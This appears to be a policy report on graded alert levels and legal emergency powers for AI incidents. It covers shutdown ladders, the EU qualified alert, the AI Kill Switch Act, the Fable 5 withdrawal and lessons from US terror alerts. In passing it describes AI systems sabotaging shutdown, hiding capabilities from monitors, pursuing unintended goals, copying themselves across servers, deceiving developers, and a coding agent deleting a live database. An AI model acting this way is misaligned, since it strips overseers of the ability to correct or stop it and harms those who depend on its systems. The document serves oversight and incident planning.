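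| 2 | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, disconnection of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of power and production, with catastrophic side effects accepted to prevent a worse outcome |

Accidents get automatic cut-offs because they come from systems that are too fast or too closely connected. Breaking the connection stops them, much as a stock exchange's circuit breaker halts a crash. Nothing is trying to defeat the cut-off, so operators can investigate and restart soon afterwards. Governments and companies can install cut-offs now with little political difficulty. If a cut-off fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

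Gruetzemacher proposes a ladder of increasingly severe measures, an idea from nuclear strategy, because a quick cut-off and restart may achieve little against an adversarial system, which can adapt to what people do. More senior officials must authorise each higher step, because the measures cause more damage and are harder to undo. Each step stays in force until investigators verify that the threat is gone.

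The framework has a step-down rule, which IST's scale lacks. Systems stopped by an automatic cut-off would restart in a restricted "safe mode" for checks, but adversarial cases would require full verification before restarting. The framework leaves methods of detection and verification to future work, so officials would not know what evidence was enough for verification.

Gruetzemacher considers automatic cut-offs generally unsuitable for Class 2 accidents, because a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. The exception would be a cut-off with an extreme threshold, for cases in which people might no longer be able to act. The accident measures also confuse severity with geographic scale. The detailed discussion arranges them by scale (facility, country, world), and the summary table assigns those scales to Classes 0, 1 and 2. Yet a fault in trading software could become a global incident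 by spreading to ten countries in a minute, and still need only the Class 0 remedy of pausing that software everywhere.

The side effects of Class 2 measures could be worse than most disasters. Gruetzemacher expects them to disrupt medical care, food and water for perhaps billions of people, and would reserve them for when humanity is about to lose control altogether. Leaders might reasonably refuse to use them even then. The proposed answer is to stockpile food and medicine and set up backup power in advance, so that a shutdown does less harm and leaders are more willing to order one. Less extreme measures also call for preparation. A government that wants the option of suspending a model that hospitals rely on should first make sure the hospitals can work without it.

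### How would an official choose the class?

The classes are defined by the response an incident merits, which makes the definitions circular. An official deciding whether to restrict a cloud network would find that restrictions are right for a Class 1 incident, but Class 1 is defined as an incident that merits such restrictions. In this report's terms, the classes are closer to response levels than to alert levels. They describe how much action is under way or justified, but not the observations that would justify it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are grey.

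Under the framework's one rule for choosing, the damage that justifies a class of containment should be roughly as large as the damage the containment would cause. Suppose shutting down part of a cloud network for a day would cost $2 billion. If officials count only damage that has already happened, they would wait until the incident has cost about $2 billion, which would mean doing nothing for weeks in the invented case of the agents with stolen card numbers.

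They could count expected damage instead, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its cost. If the agents might cause $100 billion of damage, the shutdown breaks even at a probability of 2%:

0.02 × $100 billion = $2 billion

Officials should act if the probability is 5%, which puts the expected damage at $5 billion, but not if it is 1%, which puts it at $1 billion. Nobody could tell 1% from 5% on the first morning, so the calculation would look precise but rest on a guess.

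Gruetzemacher also sorts adversarial incidents by how capable the AI system is and how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure. One of the four resulting types involves a capable system that has only just gained independence and still relies on computers that people can identify. Containment would be easiest at this stage, but a rule based on past damage would favour a mild response because the system has done little damage so far.

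Observable triggers would be more useful to an official. A plan could allow Class 1 measures if, for example, two cloud companies confirm unauthorised copies of a model and its developer has failed to stop them within two hours. These numbers would need testing in exercises, but everyone involved could check whether the condition had been met.

The official must also choose between the accidental and adversarial columns, but the framework does not explain how to distinguish the two kinds of incident. The agents renting servers might be pursuing a goal of their own, or a programming error might be starting new copies in a loop. The mildest measures in the two columns are similar, so officials could have the affected accounts isolated in either case and choose a column once they understand the cause.

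### Triggers that several countries share

Gruetzemacher notes that no single country could manage a widely distributed AI incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. The framework therefore calls for governments to negotiate shutdown protocols beforehand, but it does not specify how they would reach agreement.

Governments would first need to learn of the same incident at about the same time, and current reporting rules make that unlikely. Suppose an AI agent disables hospital computers in Europe, China and California. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with binding law. California gives the developer 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or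 serious injury. China's guidelines call for an immediate report if the company rates the incident Level 3 or above. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. One government could be deciding whether to suspend the model before another had heard of the problem.

Governments could build shared triggers on existing work. A 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory (a non-profit research institute) and Concordia AI sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as unacceptable risks. Approaching a yellow line calls for more protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can stop further development or release. The dangers it covers, including cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control, overlap heavily with those in Western companies' policies and the European code. Zhang and colleagues see this overlap as a sign that countries are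 converging. However, the lines are used to rate individual models, so governments would still have to agree on which real events, such as the theft of a model's weights, should make them act together.

Several international efforts are at an early stage. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led forum, has proposed a UN-centred framework that includes early warning and emergency response, according to AI Safety in China. In August 2026, China's industry ministry and other Chinese contributors submitted *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026) to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. It covers how to manage incidents at generative AI services, so it is more likely to align companies' procedures than to settle when governments should act jointly. The notification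 channel that the US Treasury Secretary proposed to China would help each government learn of an incident but leave it free to decide how to respond.

### The schemes compared

Of the schemes so far, only the American cyber schema links levels to action by government agencies under an official directive, and it was not designed for AI. The AI schemes either direct companies, as China's does, or are still proposals.

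| Scheme | What sets the level | What the level triggers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber severity schema | Actual or likely effect of one cyber incident | Joint activity from Level 2; possibly a federal coordination group from Level 3 | US federal agencies |
| IST warning scale | Where signs of loss of control appear, how many occur together, and harm | No preset action | Nobody |
| Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control | Economic cost, as a stand-in for severity and persistence | No preset action | Nobody |
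| TC260's emergency guidelines | Importance of services and data, business losses, social harm | The company's response plan; immediate reporting at Levels 1 to 3 | Nobody by themselves; they guide AI service providers and government response departments |
| TC260's risk grades (2025) | Where and how widely people use an AI system, and its intelligence | Safeguards suited to the risk | Nobody; guidance |
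| Company safety policies | Dangerous capabilities found in tests | More safeguards, limits on release, sometimes notice to government | The company, by its own promise; large developers in California, by law |
| EU code of practice: reporting deadlines | Type and severity of harm | A report to the authorities, within two days for the gravest infrastructure failures | Developers that sign the code |
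| Gruetzemacher's classes | The response that the incident merits | Measures from isolating one system to shutting down power | Nobody; a proposal |

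## What could a government lawfully do at each level?

The mildest measures in an alert scheme need no new law. Any government can call a meeting, telephone another government or ask a company for help. But if a government orders a developer to act, the developer can challenge the order in court, and officials must then point to a statute that covers the situation. As of December 2026, the European Union has a statutory power to issue such orders for AI models. The United States has used trade law as a substitute, and Britain would probably have to rely on its general emergency legislation.

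| Measure | Power needed | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene officials | None | Available | Available | Available |
| Obtain information from a developer | None to ask; a statute to compel | Some state reporting laws; otherwise mostly cooperation | Commission can compel | Mostly cooperation |
| Notify other states | None, within secrecy rules | Available | Available; AI Act adds a duty to inform member states | Available |
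| Ask a developer to suspend a model | None | Available | Available | Available |
| Warn the public | None, within confidentiality rules | Available | Available | Available |
| Order a restriction or shutdown | A statute | Export controls; several bills pending | Commission can restrict or recall a model | Emergency regulations, in grave cases only |

### Meetings and questions

A meeting takes a few hours of senior officials' time and settles who is in charge. Officials can call one on weak evidence, so it suits a low alert level. The main work is deciding beforehand which events trigger a meeting and who attends.

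American officials were still at that stage in May 2026. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, set out plans by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. They proposed two categories of incident. In the first, somebody attacks an AI system, for example by stealing a model or corrupting its training data. In the second, an AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction, as when a model helps somebody make a biological weapon. The second category would fill the gap that Grundy and Sadler found in Australia's definition of a cyber incident. NIST and CAISI planned to update their cyber guidance for the first category and write new recommendations for the second.

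The natural next step is to question the developer, because often only the developer can see which accounts are running a model or what its agents have been doing. This takes little effort from the government, but it takes up the time of the engineers trying to fix the problem. A company may also answer slowly or not at all. The European Commission can compel a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information, but Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, works with developers by agreement.

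The United States has no federal AI framework, which leaves AI to state laws and general-purpose statutes, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has nevertheless begun pressing companies for outside checks, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor who already knows a company's systems could save hours in an emergency, if the contract lets the auditor talk to the government.

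### Telling other governments

A government that receives a warning from abroad can search domestic cloud companies for copies of an AI agent, or protect systems that share the same weakness. But the sender has to reveal what it knows. If the US government told the Chinese government about a flaw in an American model, Chinese intelligence might exploit it before the developer fixed it. A sensible early warning would therefore describe the signs to look for but not the method of attack.

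US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety with China's Vice Premier He Lifeng before President Xi's state visit in September 2026. In October, Bessent proposed the notification channel, assuming Beijing would agree. The News International reports that Bessent worried about AI agents and about criminals or other hostile groups using AI for cyber attacks. Bessent also thought Chinese officials had only just realised how powerful their country's open-source models were.

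The two governments may disagree about what deserves a notice. China's spy chief has warned that AI could threaten political and ideological stability, so Beijing might treat a foreign chatbot's criticism of the Communist Party as an incident, while Washington would not. A list of events that both sides fear, such as agents that copy themselves or the theft of a powerful model, would avoid this disagreement.

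### Asking for a suspension and warning the public

A developer can act on a government request within minutes, before lawyers work out whether the government could order the same thing. A request can also cover a model that the company has not released, which some of the proposed American powers would not. But the company may refuse, because complying could lose it customers to a competitor whose model has the same flaw, and might breach contracts that an official order would excuse it from. Officials can reduce the risk of lost customers by sending the request to every developer whose model has the flaw.

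Requests carry more weight when an order may follow, which gives the European Commission more leverage than a British minister. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before the Commission requires anything. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding, so the provider gets some say over the remedy.

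A public warning reaches people whom the government and the developer cannot identify, such as those who have downloaded an open-weight model. They can then stop using it, disconnect it from sensitive accounts or install a security update. The warning also alerts attackers to the weakness, and people who use the model safely may abandon it. Governments seldom need a special power to issue a warning, but confidentiality rules may limit what they can repeat from a company's report. If a problem affects only one hosted service, a message from the developer to its users would reach the right people with less alarm.

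### Europe's qualified alert

Article 90 of the European Union's *AI Act* allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk. Those conditions depend mainly on how capable the model is. The panel must describe the facts, give its reasons and supply a contact at the provider.

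The alert opens the way to a series of powers in the articles that follow:

1. The Commission informs the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat. The AI Office must also tell the Board about any measure it later takes.
2. The Commission can require documents and information from the provider.
3. It can evaluate the model, and for this it can demand access to the model and its source code.
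4. It can require the provider to reduce the risk, if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.
5. It can require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Act calls the last two measures requests, but a provider that ignores them can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2026.

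After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers but does not have to, and Article 90 sets no deadline for deciding. Alerts also have no grades, so a vague worry about a new model and strong evidence that it is attacking power stations would go by the same name. The sequence suits an investigation lasting weeks better than an emergency lasting hours. The Commission might be able to move faster, because the Act requires an evaluation before risk-reduction measures but not before a restriction or recall. A preset plan could settle that legal question in advance and specify which kinds of alert justify going straight to the fifth step.

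### Britain's emergency regulations

The British government appears to have no legal power designed specifically for AI models. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, however, ministers can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The need must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations can prohibit specified activities, so they could probably stop a company in Britain from running a model. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days at most even if it does.

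The word "threatens" would let ministers act before an AI system causes damage. But the Act is suited to the top of the scale. The government did not use its emergency powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it relied on other laws. If a safeguard failed on a popular model at level 2 or 3, ministers would have few options between a voluntary request and emergency regulations. An order to a developer with no staff or servers in Britain would also be hard to enforce, so ministers might have to direct British network and cloud companies to block the service.

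### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Even without alert levels, the United States has already forced a developer to withdraw AI models. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 that let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities and learn how to exploit them. After the government heard about this, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5.

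The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Export rules can treat a foreign national's access as an export even inside the United States. As Roll Call reported, Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended the models for everyone. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

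The episode shows that an American government can act fast when it wants to, but also that a tool made for another purpose can fit the problem poorly. Export controls regulate who may use a technology, while the danger here was what the model would do once somebody got past its safeguards. An American criminal could have used the same trick as a foreign one. The department's rule therefore addressed only part of the danger, and it affected far more customers than it covered.

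Preset levels might have given officials an option short of suspension. Suppose the plan for level 2 covered a proven way around the safeguards of a widely used model. The developer would have 24 hours to block the method or switch off the affected capability, and the level would rise to 3 if it failed or if somebody began using the method in attacks. Officials would suspend the model only if the smaller remedy did not work. The plan would also include a step-down rule, for example that the level would fall once CAISI had tested the repair and could no longer get past the safeguards, so customers would have known what condition had to be met.

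A drill might have helped as much as the alert levels. If officials had asked Anthropic during a drill to exclude foreign nationals, they would have learned that the company could do so only by excluding everyone.

Alert levels would not necessarily have prevented the outage, because a scheme that made suspension the default action at its first serious level would have had the same result. The government may also have had good reasons for wanting the models offline at once. Levels don't create legal authority either. Without a new statute, the 24-hour instruction would have been a request, backed by the threat of the export controls that Commerce eventually used.

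### The AI Kill Switch Act

Several American bills would supply that statute. The one with the most detailed range of measures is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

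Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) sums up the required abilities as throttling, suspending and shutting down:

- Throttling slows a system, by limiting how fast it produces output, how many people can use it or how much computing power it gets. If a hijacked system sends out attacks at a tenth of its usual rate, defenders have more time to block each one.
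- Suspending takes the system, or particular accounts, out of use for a time.
- Shutting down turns the system off.

The bill also mentions disabling one capability and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the system. It does not define the boundary between suspension and shutdown. Even a shutdown should be reversible, because a company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its operating records.

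The Secretary could give an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Four kinds of event would count:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
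- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires harm, so in the hypothetical case of the rogue agents, the Secretary could act on the first morning if the agents were pursuing a goal that nobody had given them.

Under the bill, any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the same four-part test applies whether the Secretary wants to slow one account or turn off a model used by millions. An earlier part of the bill comes closer to alert levels. When the department writes rules for companies, it must consider a graduated framework that starts when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident, with measures matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. Companies might therefore have to prepare for action on a credible risk, while the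 Secretary could give orders only after an incident.

Limits on the government's response would depend heavily on proportionality, because the fourth kind of incident is broad. It includes cases where a system disobeys its operator in a "high-stakes context". The coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 could arguably meet that description, if its developer were large enough for the bill to apply. Shutting down a major model over one database would be unreasonable, but the bill leaves the Secretary and the courts to decide what lesser response would be proportionate.

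A modest amendment could divide the test into levels. Officials could order throttling for a credible risk, suspension of the affected model or accounts for an incident without serious harm, and a complete shutdown for mass harm or sabotage of a shutdown. They would still have to judge whether a risk was credible, but a mistake at the lowest level would do less damage.

### Deadlines, appeals and gaps in the bill

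The bill's weakest point for an emergency is its reporting deadline, which would give a company 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. In the invented case, the agents could spread for two weeks before the developer had to report them. California's 24-hour deadline for the most urgent cases is far more useful.

Once the Secretary has given an order, the company must comply as soon as practicable, tell users how the order affects them and confirm that it has obeyed, which the department must verify. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it, so a developer that had repaired its model would depend on the Secretary's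 discretion or a court ruling.

A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would overwhelm the smallest of them. A developer that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, nearly seven times the maximum fine. A court order, which the Attorney General could seek, would be a greater threat to such a company.

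The bill would not cover several dangerous situations. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to build and that a company already offers to others. It would not cover a start-up's first powerful model, because the company would have no earlier revenue, or, in most cases, a model still in development. The exception for structured testing might also exclude an incident like the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which began in an OpenAI test. The department could close some of these gaps, because the bill lets it update the definitions each year.

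The June withdrawal might also have fallen outside the bill, because people had found a way to misuse Fable 5, and the system was not pursuing its own unintended goal or sabotaging a shutdown. Even if Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, the Commerce Department could still have nothing better than export controls the next time a safeguard fails.

### Other American proposals

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer would instead give the Commerce Secretary a shutdown power. In November, Jacobs described it as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, published on 2 December, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Secretary block a model's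 release.

Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the current bills but criticise its timetable. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would lack much of the testing and monitoring needed to know when to do so.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the policy blog Policy Gradients. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it could reach a model in training. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) also defines a "critical safety incident" that developers must report, which includes theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer,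 outside a designed test, to get around controls. These observable events could serve as triggers, but the emergency power depends on a broader judgment that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would shift the decision to an earlier point by requiring government approval before a developer released an advanced model.

California's government proposed its own emergency power on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency" and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Companies would also need verified containment procedures. The governor's summary does not divide emergencies into levels, but the recommendations themselves may be more specific.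 Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praised their detailed guidance on shutdown powers.

The recommendations are not law. Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. On 2 December, Focal News' *Newsom to Fast-Track AI Safety Rules as California Transition Looms* (2026) reported an executive order from Newsom to speed up the process.

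| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Who gives the order | Condition | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | House committee | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | None for the condition; the response must be proportionate |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Commerce Secretary | "Serious and immediate danger" | None in the sponsors' description |
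| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; Trahan has since proposed changes | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | None in the description of the emergency power |
| California's recommendations | Awaiting legislation | The state | "An emergency" | None in the governor's summary |

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises the wording of the California and SAFE AI Act proposals because "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" leave whoever holds the power to decide under pressure what evidence is enough. The criticism is fair, but a statute may be the wrong place for exact triggers. Congress might need years to amend a number that a new kind of AI system had made useless. A broad condition in the law, combined with published levels that an agency can revise, would give officials a legal basis for acting and something definite to look for.

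How strict to make the condition is also politically contested. A draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in October, would have limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyber attacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that AI safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise the draft. A strict condition protects companies and their customers from rash orders, but it also rules out the mild, early measures that make a graded scheme worth having. Setting a separate condition for each measure would address much of the concern on both sides.

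State and federal powers could overlap. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding certain duties for AI developers, but none of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws. California might therefore order a developer to shut down a model completely when the federal government wanted only to slow it down. The developer would have to obey the stricter order, and federal agencies that relied on the model would lose it too. Shared alert levels, or at least an agreement that state and federal officials call each other before acting, would reduce that risk.

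### How fast a model can stop

Turning off a hosted model can take less than a minute. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI described the system as one of the controls on its own frontier work, so stopping a service spread across several cloud companies might take longer. Even so, most of the delay in an emergency will come from the time people take to notice the problem, find the right official and agree to act.

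A halt stops the model from producing anything new, but it does not undo what an agent has already done. If the agent has installed an ordinary program on a rented server, that program will keep running after the halt. Passwords the agent stole will still work. Any copies of the model on other people's servers will also keep running until somebody finds them.

### Services that depend on the model

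If a government suspends a model that a hospital uses to sort urgent referrals from routine ones, unsorted referrals will pile up, and one may be for a patient who needs treatment that day. The order could do more harm than it prevents, particularly if the original danger was small.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with this by requiring the department to consider the risk to essential infrastructure when it writes its rules, and by including backup systems among the possible measures. An older version of a model is a good backup unless it has the same fault, in which case a hospital needs a different supplier or enough trained people to do the work by hand. Bureau of AI advises organisations to record how to disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else breaks, and to test the procedure in a drill. Governments need the same information before they choose their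 preset actions. For example, they could exempt hospitals for the first 24 hours, but only if the developer can tell hospital accounts from others. Anthropic's trouble identifying users by nationality suggests that officials should check whether the developer can do this.

### Models that no order can recall

No authority can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. A government can order the developer to stop distributing the files and ask websites to take them down. It can also require cloud companies to refuse to run the model, if it has a law that covers them. These steps make the model harder to find and more expensive to use on a large scale, but they don't affect copies on private computers or in countries that ignore the order. The recall power in the EU's AI Act has the same practical limit.

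The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or similar connection, so it might not apply to a developer that only publishes model weights. When the department updates the definitions, it must consider how companies release their weights, but a wider definition would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

For these models, the strongest measures apply before release, such as the approval the MONITOR Act would require or the SAFE AI Act's power to block a launch. After release, a higher alert level can still prompt software companies to fix the weaknesses the model is good at finding, laboratories to check orders for dangerous materials more carefully, and hospitals to put extra staff on watch. Bessent argued similarly in October that the United States should put more effort into protecting crucial systems from AI threats.

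## What happened when terrorism alerts were colour-coded?

From March 2002 to April 2011, the United States rated the danger of terrorism by colour under the Homeland Security Advisory System. The federal government set the level but could not make most of the people responsible for security act on it. In the first 22 months, officials raised the national level five times and lowered it five times. They then left it at yellow, the middle colour, for more than seven years.

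### The five colours

The scheme began six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (Bush, 2002) listed measures for federal agencies to consider at each level, in addition to those for lower levels.

| Colour | Risk of attack | Some of the suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Train staff, practise plans, check buildings for weak points |
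| Blue | General | Test communications with emergency command posts, update procedures |
| Yellow | Significant | Watch important sites more closely, coordinate plans with neighbouring areas |
| Orange | High | Coordinate security with police or armed forces, take extra precautions at public events or cancel them |
| Red | Severe | Close public and government buildings, restrict transport, move specialist teams into position |

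Civilian federal agencies had to adopt the levels, but each wrote its own measures. The scheme was voluntary for states, cities and companies. The armed forces kept a separate system of five conditions, each with compulsory minimum measures that base commanders could add to.

The directive gave officials four things to weigh: how credible the information was, whether other sources supported it, how specific or imminent the threat was, and how bad the attack would be. It did not specify how much of each would justify orange. Shapiro and Cohen (2007), in *Color Bind*, point out that an earlier federal plan, from January 2001, had described the intelligence needed for each of its alert levels. They also report the American Psychological Association's complaint that each colour mixed probability with severity. A small chance of a catastrophe and a large chance of a minor attack could both be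 rated yellow.

The designers had expected to add the actions later. According to an official who worked on the scheme, agencies and local authorities were to spend a year writing down what they would do at each colour. The White House could then pick the level that would trigger the actions it wanted. But the agencies had more urgent work, each may have assumed that somebody else would write the protocols, and the scheme went into use without them.

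### Why the level never fell below yellow

The Department of Homeland Security published a list of every change with its reasons. The five national orange alerts lasted 93 days in total:

- September 2002: the anniversary of the 2001 attacks.
- February 2003: intelligence about plans to attack hotels, apartment buildings and other lightly guarded places.
- March to April 2003: the invasion of Iraq.
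- May 2003: bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco.
- December 2003 to January 2004: a surge of threat reports before the holidays.

From August 2004, officials raised the level only for particular industries. Financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington spent 101 days at orange, and mass transit spent 36 days there after the London bombings of July 2005. Officials used red once, in August 2006, after British police broke up a plot against airliners. The red alert covered only flights from the United Kingdom to the United States and lasted three days.

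Officials never lowered the level to green or blue, as FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* noted when the department reviewed the scheme in 2009. Blue meant a "general" risk of attack, which would have described most of the decade. But officials risked very little by leaving the level at yellow, and would have been blamed if they had lowered it shortly before an attack. The directive called for regular reviews but set no expiry date, so the level stayed up until someone lowered it. Airlines went to orange during the 2006 plot and were still at orange in November 2010, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010).

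Ordinary security also rose closer to the level used during alerts. When the department ended the alert for financial firms, it said they now had permanent protection that had not existed in August. This made the firms safer, but it meant the next orange alert would add less protection.

### What people did at orange

The fullest evidence comes from *Homeland Security* (2004), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. GAO sent questionnaires about three of the orange alerts to federal agencies, states and territories. It received answers from 26 of the 28 agencies and 43 of the 56 states and territories.

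Of the 24 federal agencies that answered the question, 16 had heard of at least one change in the alert level from the media before the department told them, as had 15 of 40 states. In May 2003, journalists reported the rise before officials had decided on it. Some states could not answer the public's questions because they knew no more than the public did.

The notices also lacked detail. In the last of the three alerts, only 8 of 25 agencies received any information about when an attack might come, up from four in the first. All but one of the 25 said such information would have helped them. One agency kept its orange measures in place for an extra week because nobody had told it whether Washington was still on heightened security.

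Most federal agencies did little new when the alert level rose to orange. They already ran tight security, so they typically sent out more patrols or carried on as before. States' responses varied more. One state took no extra steps because it had received no specific threat, and the emergency staff of one local authority were too busy answering 911 calls to do more. Agencies and states that did respond complained of "code-orange alert fatigue" after a few days, as guards worked overtime and other duties slipped.

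Estimates of the cost differ widely. A director at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, put it at $1 billion a week nationwide, by dividing the money Congress had set aside for a wartime security operation by the number of weeks it lasted. The US Conference of Mayors estimated $69.5 million a week for cities, based on replies from only 145 of its 1,185 members. GAO considered neither figure a sound basis for conclusions. In its own survey, federal agencies reported extra spending for the two alerts of spring 2003 that came to less than 1% of their homeland security funding for the year. Individual agencies spent between $190 and $3.7 million a day. These figures leave out the work that staff dropped to stand guard, so the true cost was higher by an unknown amount.

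### Fewer crimes on orange days

When national officials raised the alert level, police in Washington did change their behaviour, putting on extra shifts and watching the cameras on the National Mall. In *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, the economists Klick and Tabarrok (2005) used these changes to measure whether police reduce crime. This is usually hard to measure because places with a lot of crime also tend to hire a lot of police. The alerts avoided this problem because officials raised the level for reasons unrelated to car theft in Washington.

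The economists compared daily crime figures over 506 days that included four orange alerts. On orange days the city had about seven fewer crimes, a fall of 6.6%. In the police district that contains the White House and the Mall, the fall was 15%, according to Florida State University's *More cops on beat reduce crime on street, FSU study shows*. Ridership on the city's underground railway barely changed, which suggests that crime did not fall just because potential victims stayed at home.

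Tabarrok's later textbook with Tyler Cowen gives a general estimate that 10% more police means about 3% less crime. On that estimate, a 15% fall in crime implies roughly 50% more policing in the central district, which is a large response to a change of colour. The study shows that an alert level can change what people do if it reaches an organisation that has spare hours and already knows how to use them, but it does not show that the alerts prevented any terrorism.

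Other police forces had less reason to keep responding. Shapiro and Cohen report that police in Phoenix, Arizona, switched to twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, but did nothing comparable for later ones.

### How the alerts lost the public's trust

In March 2003, 73% of Americans could name the current colour, according to polls that Shapiro and Cohen collected. Only 57% thought the scheme gave them useful information, and 9% had changed their daily routine because of it. By August 2004, 38% of likely voters believed the government might be using the alerts for political reasons.

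They had some grounds for suspicion. President Bush's approval rating rose by about 2.75 points after major terror warnings, even after researchers allowed for the economy and other events. In 2005 Tom Ridge, who had run the department, recalled that others in government had sometimes been "really aggressive" about raising the level when his own staff saw little reason to. This doesn't prove that anybody invented a threat. But the government could not publish the intelligence behind an alert and had no other way to show that the decision was honest.

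In February 2003 the administration lowered the alert level from orange to yellow. An unnamed official told reporters that this was done so that the level could go back up when the Iraq war began. From orange, the next step up was red, which meant closing public buildings and perhaps causing panic. If the official was right, the measures attached to red were so disruptive that they distorted the rating below it. Officials running an AI scheme would have a similar incentive to lower the rating early if level 4 automatically shut down a popular model.

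Shapiro and Cohen explain the loss of trust with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives:

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alert)

Suppose a police chief thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack in any month. The chief expects the government to issue an alert before 80% of attacks and in 10% of months without an attack. When an alert arrives, the chief should put the chance of an attack at about 7.5%. After several alerts with no attack, the chief may decide that the government issues them in 30% of months without an attack. The next alert should then raise the chief's estimate to only 2.6%.

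The chief also has to consider how many places the alert covers. If it covers 1,000 equally likely targets, a 7.5% chance of an attack somewhere means a chance of less than one in 10,000 for each. If it names ten buildings, the chance is about one in 130 for each, and extra guards start to look worthwhile.

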